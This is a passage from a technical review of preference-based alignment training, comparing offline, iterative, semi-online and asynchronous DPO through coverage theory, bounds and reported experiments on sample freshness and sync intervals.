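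Shorter rounds do not remove every problem. The refusal experiment went wrong using pairs sampled from the starting model, so sampling such pairs more often could repeat the damage. Drift from the original model can also accumulate over many short rounds, even if each round adds only a little.

### Can one better round replace several?

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, question whether new responses are the main reason iterative DPO does better than offline DPO. Iterative DPO usually also adds a separate preference model trained on the original comparisons. This model cannot contain more information about the labeller than those comparisons do, but it may extract that information better than DPO does.

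Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because the implicit reward is more flexible, and so more likely to fit noise. It adds up log ratios for every token, whereas a separate preference model reduces each response to a single score through one small output layer. When they randomly flipped the labels, the implicit reward could memorise them completely, but the separate model could not.

Their method, DP3O, brings the separate model into a single offline round. It first trains the preference model on the fixed dataset, then uses its estimated probability $\hat p$ that $y_w$ is better to soften the label. DPO's target for each recorded preference is 1, while DP3O's is

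$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p.$$

If $\hat p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.8. The loss on the pair is lowest when the implicit reward gap is $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ and rises if the gap grows further, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. But the target constrains only the gap, so both responses can still lose probability together.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a 2.8B Pythia model with a gold reward model as the judge. Iterative DPO used a third of the prompts in each round, with eight new responses per prompt. Each win rate below is an average over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's preferred responses.

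| Method | Average win rate | Gain in gold reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 0.16 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 1.20 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 hours |

The paper describes DP3O's performance as comparable to iterative DPO, but iterative DPO's third round scored almost 5 points higher. DP3O closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO in 42% less time than iterative DPO. This suggests that a good part of the benefit of iteration comes from using the old labels better, and that new responses add to it. The experiment used a small model and only 4,700 training prompts, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. On Mistral 7B, Zhang and colleagues again found similar performance in about half the training time.

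The ranking reversed when the original labels were unreliable. With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O won 59.6% of comparisons and the third round of iterative DPO won 54.4%. With 45% flipped, DP3O won 39.9%, while iterative DPO fell from 19.3% after its first round to 11.3% after its third. Iterative DPO used new responses in every round, but the accuracy of the preference model that labelled them was close to chance, and DPO treated the labels as certain.

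## How new rounds improve the data

Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests that new responses provide a benefit that better use of old labels cannot. Kim and colleagues explain this benefit with their coverage improvement principle. If a round has enough data, training brings the policy closer to the target policy. Its responses then resemble the target's more closely, so the next comparisons are more informative and the next round leaves a smaller error.

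They prove this for a simplified model, the linear softmax policy. A fixed function $\phi$ describes each response by $d$ numbers, called features, and training adjusts one weight per feature:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}.$$

The policy is the starting model $\pi_0$ when all its weights are zero, and $\pi_0$ remains the reference model in every round. The labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model. The target is the optimal policy for the usual RLHF objective, and its weights, $\theta^*$, lie within a distance $R$ of zero. The error of a policy is the distance between its weights and $\theta^*$. The KL divergence between the policy and the target is at most the square of this error.

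### The limit on offline learning

A comparison can teach the model about a feature only if the two responses differ in it. If every sampled answer is equally formal, the labels can't show how much the labeller values formality. The coverage constant $C$ is therefore the smallest number such that, for every combination of features, the variance among the target's responses is at most $C$ times the variance among the sampled ones.

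Let $C(r)$ be the largest such constant among sampling policies with an error of at most $r$. It equals 1 when $r = 0$ and is always at most $e^{2r}$. The feature vectors have length at most 1, so an error of $r$ changes a response's exponential weight by a factor of at most $e^r$, and normalizing the probabilities changes them by at most another factor of $e^r$.

Suppose a learner has $n$ labelled pairs from the starting model and nothing else. In the worst case, its expected error is at least of order

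$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,C(R)}{n}},$$

so the squared error shrinks like coverage divided by sample size. This lower bound holds for every way of learning from those pairs, and a better loss function cannot beat it.

In one of the hard cases behind the bound, the target is nearly uniform over $d$ responses, but the starting model produces one response $e^R$ times as often as any other. With ten responses and $R = 5$, that response makes up 94% of the samples, and 89% of the pairs compare it with itself, so their labels carry no information. Collecting more data from the same model helps only slowly, because most of the new pairs are uninformative too. Real starting models may be much better, since the bound describes the worst case.

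### The bound for one round

Kim and colleagues then bound the error after one round of DPO. If the sampling policy has an error of at most $r_k$ and the round has $n$ pairs, the new error is at most $r_{k+1}$ with probability $1 - \delta$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{52\, d\, e^{4\beta R}}{\lambda \beta^2 n}\; C(r_k)\, \log\frac{9\beta R n}{\delta}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of the target's responses along any feature direction. The bound applies if $r_{k+1}$ is no larger than $R$ or $1/(2\beta)$.

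The proof starts with how well DPO predicts the labeller's verdicts. With $n$ pairs, its mean squared error is roughly $d/n$ on pairs like those in the batch. This also bounds the error in the gaps between implicit rewards, but the bound is larger by a factor of $e^{4\beta R}$, because a verdict that is already nearly certain hardly changes when the reward gap grows. For two independent samples, the mean squared error of the gap is twice the variance of the reward error under the sampling policy. Multiplying the bound on this variance by the coverage constant gives a bound on the variance under the target, and dividing that by $\lambda$ gives a bound on the distance between the weights.

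The analysis so far applies to a fixed batch from a fixed policy. Replacing $r_k$ with $R$ in the formula gives a guarantee for ordinary offline DPO. In the theorem, each round is therefore an offline estimation problem, and the rounds help because each has better data than the last.

The setting also rules out the failure that Song and colleagues constructed, in which a policy fits the data well but puts its probability on a response that isn't in the data. A large enough batch that varies in every feature direction determines all the weights, and the weights determine the probability of every response, including unsampled ones. A real round with a handful of responses per prompt doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid this failure.

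### A simplified recursion

Applying the one-round bound repeatedly gives a recursion. For illustration, suppose the coverage constant is as bad as it can be, $e^{2r}$, and replace all the other factors with an invented constant:

$$r_{k+1}^2 = 0.002\, e^{2 r_k}.$$

| Training | Total data, in batches | Error | Coverage factor for the next batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 3.00 | 403 |
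| After round 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 6.0 |
| After round 2 | 2 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| One offline batch of the same total size | 3 | 0.52 | – |

The coverage factor of 403 applies to all of the offline learner's data, but only to the iterative learner's first round of data. The offline learner would need about 324 batches to reach an error of 0.05, while the iterative learner needs three.

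A fourth round would lower the error only to 0.047. Coverage is almost perfect by then, so the size of the latest batch limits the accuracy. Extra rounds cannot average away the noise in the labels because each round trains only on its own batch. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that instead adds each new comparison to a growing dataset and trains on all of it.

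The gains also depend on a large enough batch. If each batch were a tenth of the size, the upper bounds on the error after successive rounds would be 2.84, 2.42, 1.59, 0.70, 0.28 and 0.19. Progress is slow at first and then speeds up as coverage improves. With batches a twelfth of the original size, the bounds are 3.11, 3.48 and 5.02, and they keep growing. This growth doesn't prove that training would fail, but the theory no longer guarantees any improvement.

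### The total number of comparisons

Kim and colleagues prove that if the batch size is above a threshold proportional to $C(R)$, the squared error after $K$ rounds is at most the larger of two terms. The first is roughly $R^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs per round. The second is $R^2 q^{2K}$, where $q$ is a chosen number between 0 and 1, and a smaller $q$ requires a larger batch. The second term falls exponentially with $K$, so the number of rounds needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only with $\log(R/\varepsilon)$.

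Leaving out constants, some logarithms and the dependence on dimension, the total numbers of comparisons are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{iterative}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Suppose $R = 5$ and $C(R) = 10{,}000$.

| Desired error | Offline | Iterative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 | 26 |
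| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 | 400 |

The paper's introduction gives the iterative total as $C(R)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, omitting the $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term that dominates in the second row of the table. Learning very precisely from noisy labels still takes a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but iteration keeps poor coverage from multiplying that number.

Varying the batch size between rounds can be more efficient than using equal batches. To shrink an error of $r$ by a fixed proportion, a round needs a batch of about $C(r)/r^2$. With $C(r) = e^{2r}$, this is 45 at an error of 3, 7.4 at 1 and 122 at 0.1, in arbitrary units. Batches should therefore be large early, when coverage is poor, smaller in between, and large again at the end, when the aim is precision.

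If $C(r)$ grows faster than $r^2$, using shrinking batches followed by one large final batch takes about $\log R$ rounds, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The first and last batches then contain most of the data. In the simplified recursion, batches of 1, 0.1 and 1.9 units lower the error to 0.046, compared with 0.050 for three equal batches. Dong and colleagues split their prompts equally across three rounds.

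### How much the assumptions matter

The theorem assumes that every label is a random draw from the true Bradley-Terry probabilities. If a reward model or a language-model judge supplies the labels instead, new rounds still improve coverage, but the policy converges to that labeller's preferences, including its mistakes, rather than the true ones.

Some setting of the weights must also reproduce the target policy. Otherwise the bound has an additional error term, and Kim and colleagues do not claim that further rounds would remove it. The target's responses must also vary in every feature direction, or $\lambda$ would be zero. The totals above assume that $\beta$ is about $1/R$, so that the true rewards stay within a moderate range.

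The theorem requires each round to minimise the DPO loss completely. This is straightforward in the linear model because the loss is convex, so it has no misleading local minima, and the weights are confined to a ball of radius $R$. Large neural networks have neither property. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality can peak early in a single pass over the data, so developers often do better by stopping well before the minimum. The theorem does not model this early peak, so it gives no guidance on when to stop.

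The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in planning. With ten features, the largest possible $\lambda$ (0.1), $\beta = 0.1$, $R = 10$, 95% confidence and perfect coverage, the formula requires about 730 million pairs to guarantee an error of 1. Real rounds succeed with tens of thousands. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how the data requirement scales than for how much data a particular round needs.

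Repeated sampling improves the data only after some informative responses have appeared, so the first batch remains an obstacle. Both offline and iterative learners need about $C(R)$ comparisons before they learn anything reliable. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a counterexample for methods that, like DNO, allow circular preferences. The reference model gives two of three responses a probability of only $e^{-1/(4\beta)}$ each. At $\beta = 0.02$, that is about four in a million, so a learner would need an average of about 67,000 pairs to see either one. A batch without them compares the common response only with itself. Its labels provide no signal for updating the policy, so the next batch is likely to look the same.

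### Convergence for other reasons

Some proofs that iterative DPO converges do not depend on better coverage. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) first assume that training can change each response's probability separately. Under this assumption, a gradient step makes a response more likely if its true chance of winning comparisons exceeds the chance implied by the current policy. The change is proportional to this difference and to how often the response appears in the data. The assumption is only a first approximation, because in their experiments with a real model, responses similar to the preferred one also became more likely.

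They then study iterative DPO in a model where each response is a number. The correct number is a linear function of the prompt, the reward falls with the squared distance from it, and the policy adds random noise to its own guess. The reference model moves to the latest policy after every round. If $\sigma_0^2$ is the initial variance of the noise, the remaining error after $t$ rounds is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

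of the original error. With $\beta = 2\sigma_0^2$, the error falls to a half, a third and a quarter after successive rounds, which is much slower than the exponential convergence in the linear softmax model.

This result provides little evidence about the effect of fresh data. It assumes that the sampling distribution gives some probability to every possible response and that each round minimises the expected loss exactly. Under those assumptions, old samples would produce the same sequence of policies as new ones. The policy improves because each round updates the reference and then applies the reward again.

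They also make a separate argument for better samples, based on training speed. Suppose that one response in each pair is the best of several samples and the other is an ordinary sample. When the policy is far from the correct answer, this increases both the upper bound on the gradient and the curvature of the loss, which generally makes optimisation easier. But close to the correct answer, the curvature falls to three quarters of its usual value or less. Selecting the best samples is therefore most useful early in training, at least in this model.

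The accompanying experiment used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and replaced the preferred responses in a dataset with the current model's best responses. The second round of replacements brought a small gain. The model trained on the second set won 52.1% of comparisons against the model trained on the first set, and 58.6% against a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original dataset.

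*Why Self-Rewarding Works* reports another kind of convergence. It measures the starting model's quality by averaging one divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that response has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.8, the value is about 87. When the average is large, a single round is unreliable, but its effect on the final error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. This resembles coverage improvement, but the policy converges on the responses to which it already gives high probability, whether or not they are good.

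### How few rounds are enough

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, show that two stages of sampling can be enough if the reference model covers the possible responses well. The learner first fits a reward model to comparisons of the reference model's responses. It then optimises a policy for that reward, samples a second batch from the policy and refits the reward model to both batches. For rewards within a fixed range, the two batches have sizes of about

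$$\frac{D^2}{\beta^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},$$

where $D^2$ measures how badly an error in the reward can grow outside the reference model's usual responses, and $\varepsilon$ is now the shortfall on the RLHF objective. This shortfall behaves like a squared error in the weights, which is why the cost grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

With $\beta = 0.1$, $D^2 = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first batch has 5,000 comparisons and the second has 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The coverage constant affects only the first batch. Once the reward model is accurate to within $\beta$ on every response, the probabilities that the intermediate and final policies give any response differ by at most a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. Making the final answer more precise then requires a larger second batch but no better coverage.

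Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ term by more than a constant factor when $\varepsilon$ is small. But under the weaker local coverage condition, they can prove only that coverage multiplies the total number of samples needed. Their method also relies on a reward model with bounded scores, which they note DPO does not have. Kim and colleagues prove a two-round guarantee for DPO itself, but only by adding specially designed samples to those from the current policy.

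Older work on bandits helps explain why a few rounds can do almost as well as continuous updating. In a dueling bandit, a learner repeatedly picks pairs from a fixed set of options, sees which option wins each comparison and tries to find the best one. Its regret is the total loss from trying worse options. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives upper and lower bounds on regret for $T$ comparisons in $B$ rounds, and both contain the factor $T^{1/B}$. For a million comparisons, that factor is a million with one round, 1,000 with two, 100 with three and 10 with six, so most of the benefit of adapting comes in the first few rounds.

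The algorithm in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) nearly matches the best fully sequential methods while using about $\log T$ rounds. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) cites algorithms that need only about $\log\log T$ updates (less than 3 for a million observations) when rewards are linear and observed directly. These algorithms can choose any option to test, but a language model cannot list all its possible responses, and ordinary iterative DPO tests only those the current policy generates.

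A newer result for language models is less encouraging. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses an algorithm called KimiPO and shows how many updates are enough to guarantee a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this number grows with the fourth root of the base model's coverage constant and with $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$. Raising the coverage constant from 1 to 10,000 would multiply it by about ten, and making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller would multiply it by about 32. This doesn't contradict the other theorems, since KimiPO is not DPO and the assumptions differ, but their small numbers of rounds may not carry over to every training method.

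*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) proves that DPO converges linearly with uniform sampling and quadratically with a sampler designed for the paper. These rates describe progress over training steps, not rounds. Linear convergence might reduce an error from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.001, while quadratic convergence might reduce it from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.0001. But the proof assumes exact gradients, which would require unlimited data at every step. Kim and colleagues add that it gives every response its own adjustable score, which is unrealistic for a language model.

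*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that updates after every comparison. It pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference model and never deliberately tries uncertain responses. Its total regret after $T$ comparisons still grows only with $\log T$. This is because the KL penalty limits how much more or less likely a response can be under the optimal policy than under the reference model. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The regret bound includes the same factor in its constant, so poor coverage still weakens the guarantee.

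### Learning the best response or the whole policy

The measure of success also affects how much slower offline learning is. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) considers only whether the learned reward ranks the best response first. Under his assumptions, comparisons of the reference model's responses are enough, and the number needed for an expected loss of $\varepsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If a learner keeps sampling from its current policy, its total expected loss stays below a fixed limit, however long it continues.

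Identifying the best response is easier than recovering the target policy. In the toy example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose a learner estimates these rewards as 0.3, 0.9 and 1.6. Its loss by Kang's measure is zero because it correctly ranks C as best. However, its policy at $\beta = 0.5$ produces C only 46% of the time and A 20% of the time, compared with 66% and 7% for the optimal policy.

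The fast rate requires a minimum gap between the best response and every alternative that the reference model could generate. Such a gap is plausible for a short list of candidates but much less plausible for all possible texts, since changing one word of an excellent answer may hardly affect its quality. Kang's result is therefore most relevant when a learned reward is used to select from a set of finished responses. Iterative DPO produces a policy that people sample from directly, so the probabilities of responses other than the best one also matter, and the coverage of each batch remains important for those.

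## Experiments on fresh and stale samples

The coverage theorem implies that fresh samples should work better than stale ones, but its constants are too loose to predict by how much. Experiments can measure the difference by keeping the loss, prompts and labeller the same and changing only which version of the model writes the responses.

### The same data in a different order

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their policies had only 770 million parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but one test isolates the effect of freshness unusually well.

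The experiments used four public datasets: summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. In place of human judges, a preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every pair in the datasets and later evaluated the trained policies.

The offline learner trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online learner first fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same pairs. At every update, it sampled two responses per prompt from the current policy, and the preference model picked the winner. Both learners minimised the IPO loss, a fixed-gap alternative to the DPO loss. The online learner had no extra information about the 11B model's preferences, because its labels came from a model trained on the same pairs.

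Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy can look better just by moving further from it. The online learner generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The gap was clearest on summaries and helpful dialogue. The online learner did better even though the offline learner was tuned more, with a sweep over learning rates, penalties and training lengths.

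To test whether the online learner won because it saw a wider variety of responses, Tang and colleagues saved everything the online run had generated, about 128,000 labelled pairs in 4,000 batches. They trained a new copy of the starting model on these pairs, without sampling new responses. When the batches came in their original order, the copy reproduced the online result, apart from small numerical differences due to hardware. This is expected, because the same starting weights and the same data in the same order produce the same updates.

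Shuffling the saved pairs removed most of the gain. The learner trained on the same prompts, responses and labels, but on most datasets it did little better than with ordinary offline training. Chatbot Arena was a partial exception, where the shuffled data gave results close to those of online training.

The variety of the responses alone therefore can't explain the online advantage. In the original order, each batch came from the current policy. After shuffling, an early update might use responses from a much later policy, and a late update might use responses from the starting model. The order would not affect a learner that minimised the loss completely, because the average over all pairs is the same. Real training takes a limited number of steps, so part of the benefit of fresh data seems to come from what each step corrects, in addition to what the dataset contains.

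The samples do not have to be in exact order. Performance stayed about the same with light shuffling and fell only when the shuffling became heavy. This is encouraging for iterative DPO, where responses are slightly out of date for most of a round. But the evidence is indirect, because shuffling also brings in samples from later policies, while a round uses only samples from earlier ones.

### Responses from a stronger policy

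The damage from shuffling might come from moving weak responses, generated early in the run, to the end of training. If so, better responses should help. Tang and colleagues had the final online policy, which had a high win rate, generate both responses to each prompt, and the 11B model labelled the pairs. Offline training on this dataset barely improved on the starting model, even after 20,000 updates.

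Tang and colleagues also tried pairs with one response from the online policy after 800 updates and one from the final policy. The two responses differed more in quality, but this didn't help either. Results improved when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. This also explains why the original datasets were hard to beat, since the starting model had been fine-tuned on the responses in them.

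This fits poorly with the coverage theorem, which implies that samples from a near-optimal policy should be the most informative. The theorem assumes a linear model, in which what the learner learns about one response carries over to the others, but this isn't guaranteed in a neural network. If the learner almost never writes either response in a pair, changing their relative probability may hardly affect what it does write. Useful data probably has to include the learner's current answers as well as better ones. Tsai and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their teacher's answers helped in a dataset that also contained the policy's own.

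Tang and colleagues suggest that existing theory fails here because it assumes the data covers every possible response. They also take the theory to imply that training should improve on the policy that generated the data. That is too strong, because the formula for the optimum starts from the reference model, and the result need not surpass a data-generating policy that is much better than that model. Still, the formula doesn't obviously explain why training achieves so little.

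### Ranking pairs and writing answers

Tang and colleagues also tested how well each policy's implicit reward ranked responses. The offline policies ranked 60–70% of the pairs in the original datasets correctly. The online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing, yet they generated better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline runs, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated, as Rafailov and colleagues found.

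Tang and colleagues attribute this to the changing data. As soon as an online policy makes progress on the current pairs, the next pairs come from a different distribution, so the policy never becomes good at ranking any fixed set, though it does move probability towards better responses. The offline policy gets better at ranking the same pairs, often through likelihood displacement. The preferred responses in the dataset lost probability in every kind of run, but most sharply in the offline runs.

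The harm from shuffling also depended on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a simple loss that trains the model to imitate the better of two responses and ignores the other. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on most datasets, but training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Order probably matters less here because a good answer is worth imitating whichever policy produced it.

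Larger policies were less sensitive too. With models of up to 11 billion parameters, shuffled data came closer to the online result on two of the three datasets. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly.

### Changing the sync interval

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at several values of the sync interval $s$.

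In these experiments, "offline" means that the starting model writes all the responses. Offline training is thus a single round of iterative DPO, with no initial distribution shift because the samples are the model's own. Any advantage of more frequent syncing is in addition to what that first round already achieves.

The mathematics experiments used about 257,000 problems and a program that checks final answers. Each pair contained a randomly chosen correct solution and an incorrect one. The experiments on general instructions used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each pair contained the responses that an 8B reward model scored highest and lowest. In the table below, Math500 and NuminaMath are mathematics tests, and GPT-4o is the judge for the other two benchmarks.

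| Training | s | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

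(The headings in the paper's main results table do not match its numbers. The assignment here follows the form of the error margins and a second table that repeats some of the scores.)

On mathematics, syncing every 100 updates worked as well as syncing after every update. The Math500 scores for $s = 100$, 10 and 1 differ by about the size of their standard errors, which are 1.1 to 1.3 points. With 64 problems per batch, 100 updates cover 6,400 problems, so this setting is close to ordinary iterative DPO with short rounds, such as those of *AIPO*.

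The gap of about five points between offline DPO and the rest in mathematics may also be due to the reference model, because the offline run kept the original while the other DPO runs replaced theirs at every sync. The instruction-following runs do not have this problem, because all of them kept the original reference. The gap there was much larger, with offline DPO gaining 7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO gaining 31.

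The size of the gap also depends on the judge. When an older version of GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2, the starting model scored 27.3%, offline DPO 53.2% and online DPO 83.1%. Offline training thus achieved 46% of the online gain with this judge, but only 24% with GPT-4o. Syncing less often, by going from $s = 1$ to $s = 10$, lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7 points with GPT-4o as the judge but by less than 1 with the older model.

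Syncing every 100 updates worked for mathematics but failed for instructions, perhaps because there were far fewer instruction prompts. With 32 prompts per batch, a pass over the 1,000 instructions takes about 32 updates, so the policy would have gone through the set about three times between syncs. In mathematics, 100 updates cover less than 3% of the problems. The runs also differed in other ways, including a KL penalty ten times weaker for instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

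Infrequent syncing can save time because the model can generate all the responses for an interval in parallel, without waiting for the next set of weights. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the saving to grow with $s$ and to be most valuable for large models, where generation takes a lot of compute, but they do not measure it.

In mathematics, the variety of the model's next-token choices fell sharply in all the online and semi-online runs, even with more frequent syncing. Offline training may have had the same effect, but the measurement could not detect it because the responses still came from the starting model. Adding a loss term to preserve variety did not reliably fix this drop.

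### New rounds or more passes over old data

More rounds also mean more training, which might explain some of the improvement. Kim and colleagues controlled for this by comparing three rounds of DPO with three passes over the first round's data. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model labelled two new responses per prompt in each round.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) |
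|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% |
| One round | 39.8% |
| Two rounds | 43.2% |
| Three rounds | 45.4% |
| Three passes over first-round data | 41.3% |

Two more passes over the old data raised the score from one round by about 1.4 points, while two new rounds raised it by 5.6. Without the correction for length, the final scores were closer, at 43.5% and 41.2%. The models scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, although the one trained on old data did slightly better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The paper gives no error margins for these scores.

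They repeated the comparison with a loss that uses the reward model's estimated probability of each preference instead of a definite winner. Three rounds reached 44.0%, while three passes over the old data reached 36.5%, less than the 37.9% after one round. With the earlier loss, more old data had helped slightly.

A second experiment trained a small Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, comparing five rounds of training with five passes over the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, win rates and reward scores kept rising over the rounds. With repeated passes over the first round's data, they levelled off early and even fell after the first pass.

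These experiments equalise the amount of training but not the amount of data. Three rounds produce three times as many different pairs as one, so some of their advantage could come from quantity alone. A stricter test would compare three rounds with a single round that uses three times as many samples from the starting model. Singh and colleagues ran such a test on ReST-EM and found only a small advantage for repeated rounds. The replay experiment by Tang and colleagues also rules out quantity as the explanation, since its shuffled and ordered datasets contained the same pairs.

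### Why the gap varies

Using fresh rather than stale samples raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 4 points in Kim and colleagues' experiments and by 23 in Lanchantin and colleagues'. Both teams started from similar Llama models, and their offline runs used the model's own responses. One likely reason for the difference is that the policy moved further from the data in Lanchantin and colleagues' offline run. That run had up to 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts, or about 48 passes, while Kim and colleagues' run made three passes over a much larger set. Its KL penalty was also one-fifth as strong. But nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and the two teams also used different labellers and judges.

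Results vary even more in studies that compare a model's own responses with those of other models. In these studies, "off-policy" data means text from other models, not old samples from the model being trained. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?*, trained three models on each kind of data, using the same reward model for all the labels. The table gives the change in length-controlled win rate after one round.

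| Starting model | Responses from other models | The model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Llama 3 had already been trained extensively on preferences, but this version of Zephyr had only learned from example answers. After one round on other models' responses, Zephyr also benefited more from its own, gaining 12.5 points from a second round on them, compared with 3.0 from a second round on the existing dataset. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses in an early stage of alignment and high-quality ones in a later stage.

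*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports the same pattern. Responses from other models worked better for a lightly trained Mistral model, while instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models did better with their own. A weak model's samples may contain too few good answers to learn from, which is the first-batch problem from the theory of coverage. Starting with an existing dataset and then moving to the model's own samples is a reasonable way to address this problem.

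Which responses work better also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own responses beat training on other models' responses by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, but did worse by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. A model may improve at tasks with a correct answer by fixing its own mistakes, whereas in open-ended writing it may benefit more from styles it would not produce by itself.

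### Training while the next responses are generated

If a training system always generates samples with the newest policy, the machines that generate text sit idle during each update, and the machines that train sit idle while they wait for new text. Asynchronous training runs both processes at once, so the policy always learns from slightly old samples. Researchers who build these systems need to know how much delay training can tolerate. The answer also helps determine how long a round can be.

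In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) first measured the effect of delay without running anything in parallel. They generated enough responses for $N$ updates, made those updates, and then generated more with the new policy. They compare this to Meta's training of Llama 3.1 in rounds. Each run had 256 updates, so $N = 64$ gives four rounds, as many as in the longest iterative DPO recipes.

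The task was summarisation, with Pythia models as policies and a 6.7B reward model in place of human judges. With PPO, one and two updates per batch gave similar results, and the win rate fell as $N$ increased further. However, all the PPO runs followed the same curve of win rate against KL divergence. Old samples slowed the policy's progress along that curve but did not worsen the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

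DPO on newly sampled pairs was the most robust to delay and the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that this robustness comes from the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses. Having two samples per prompt is not enough to explain it, because fine-tuning on the better of two responses was less robust.

This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffling did little harm when the loss only imitated good responses. The difference may be due to the kind of old data each experiment used. A shuffled dataset contains excellent responses from the end of the online run, which are useful to imitate at any time, whereas a delayed batch contains only responses from an earlier and usually weaker policy, and imitating these holds the learner back.

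Larger policies tolerated old samples better. At 410 million parameters, runs with $N = 16$ and $N = 32$ ended far from the best result, while at 2.8 billion even $N = 64$ came close to it. A larger reward model reduced overoptimisation but did not make training more tolerant of old samples.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then built a truly asynchronous version, in which each update used responses generated one step earlier. They used it to train Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot and to train Rho 1B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on school mathematics problems.

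| Task | Synchronous DPO | Asynchronous DPO | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, win rate against human-written answers | 57.2% | 57.2% | 38% |
| School mathematics, problems solved | 52.2% | 52.6% | 41% |

When generation is the bottleneck, idle training machines can reuse each batch for two or three updates. This gave the two smaller policies a higher win rate for the same number of generated responses, but they moved further from the starting model to reach a given win rate.

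### How much delay is too much

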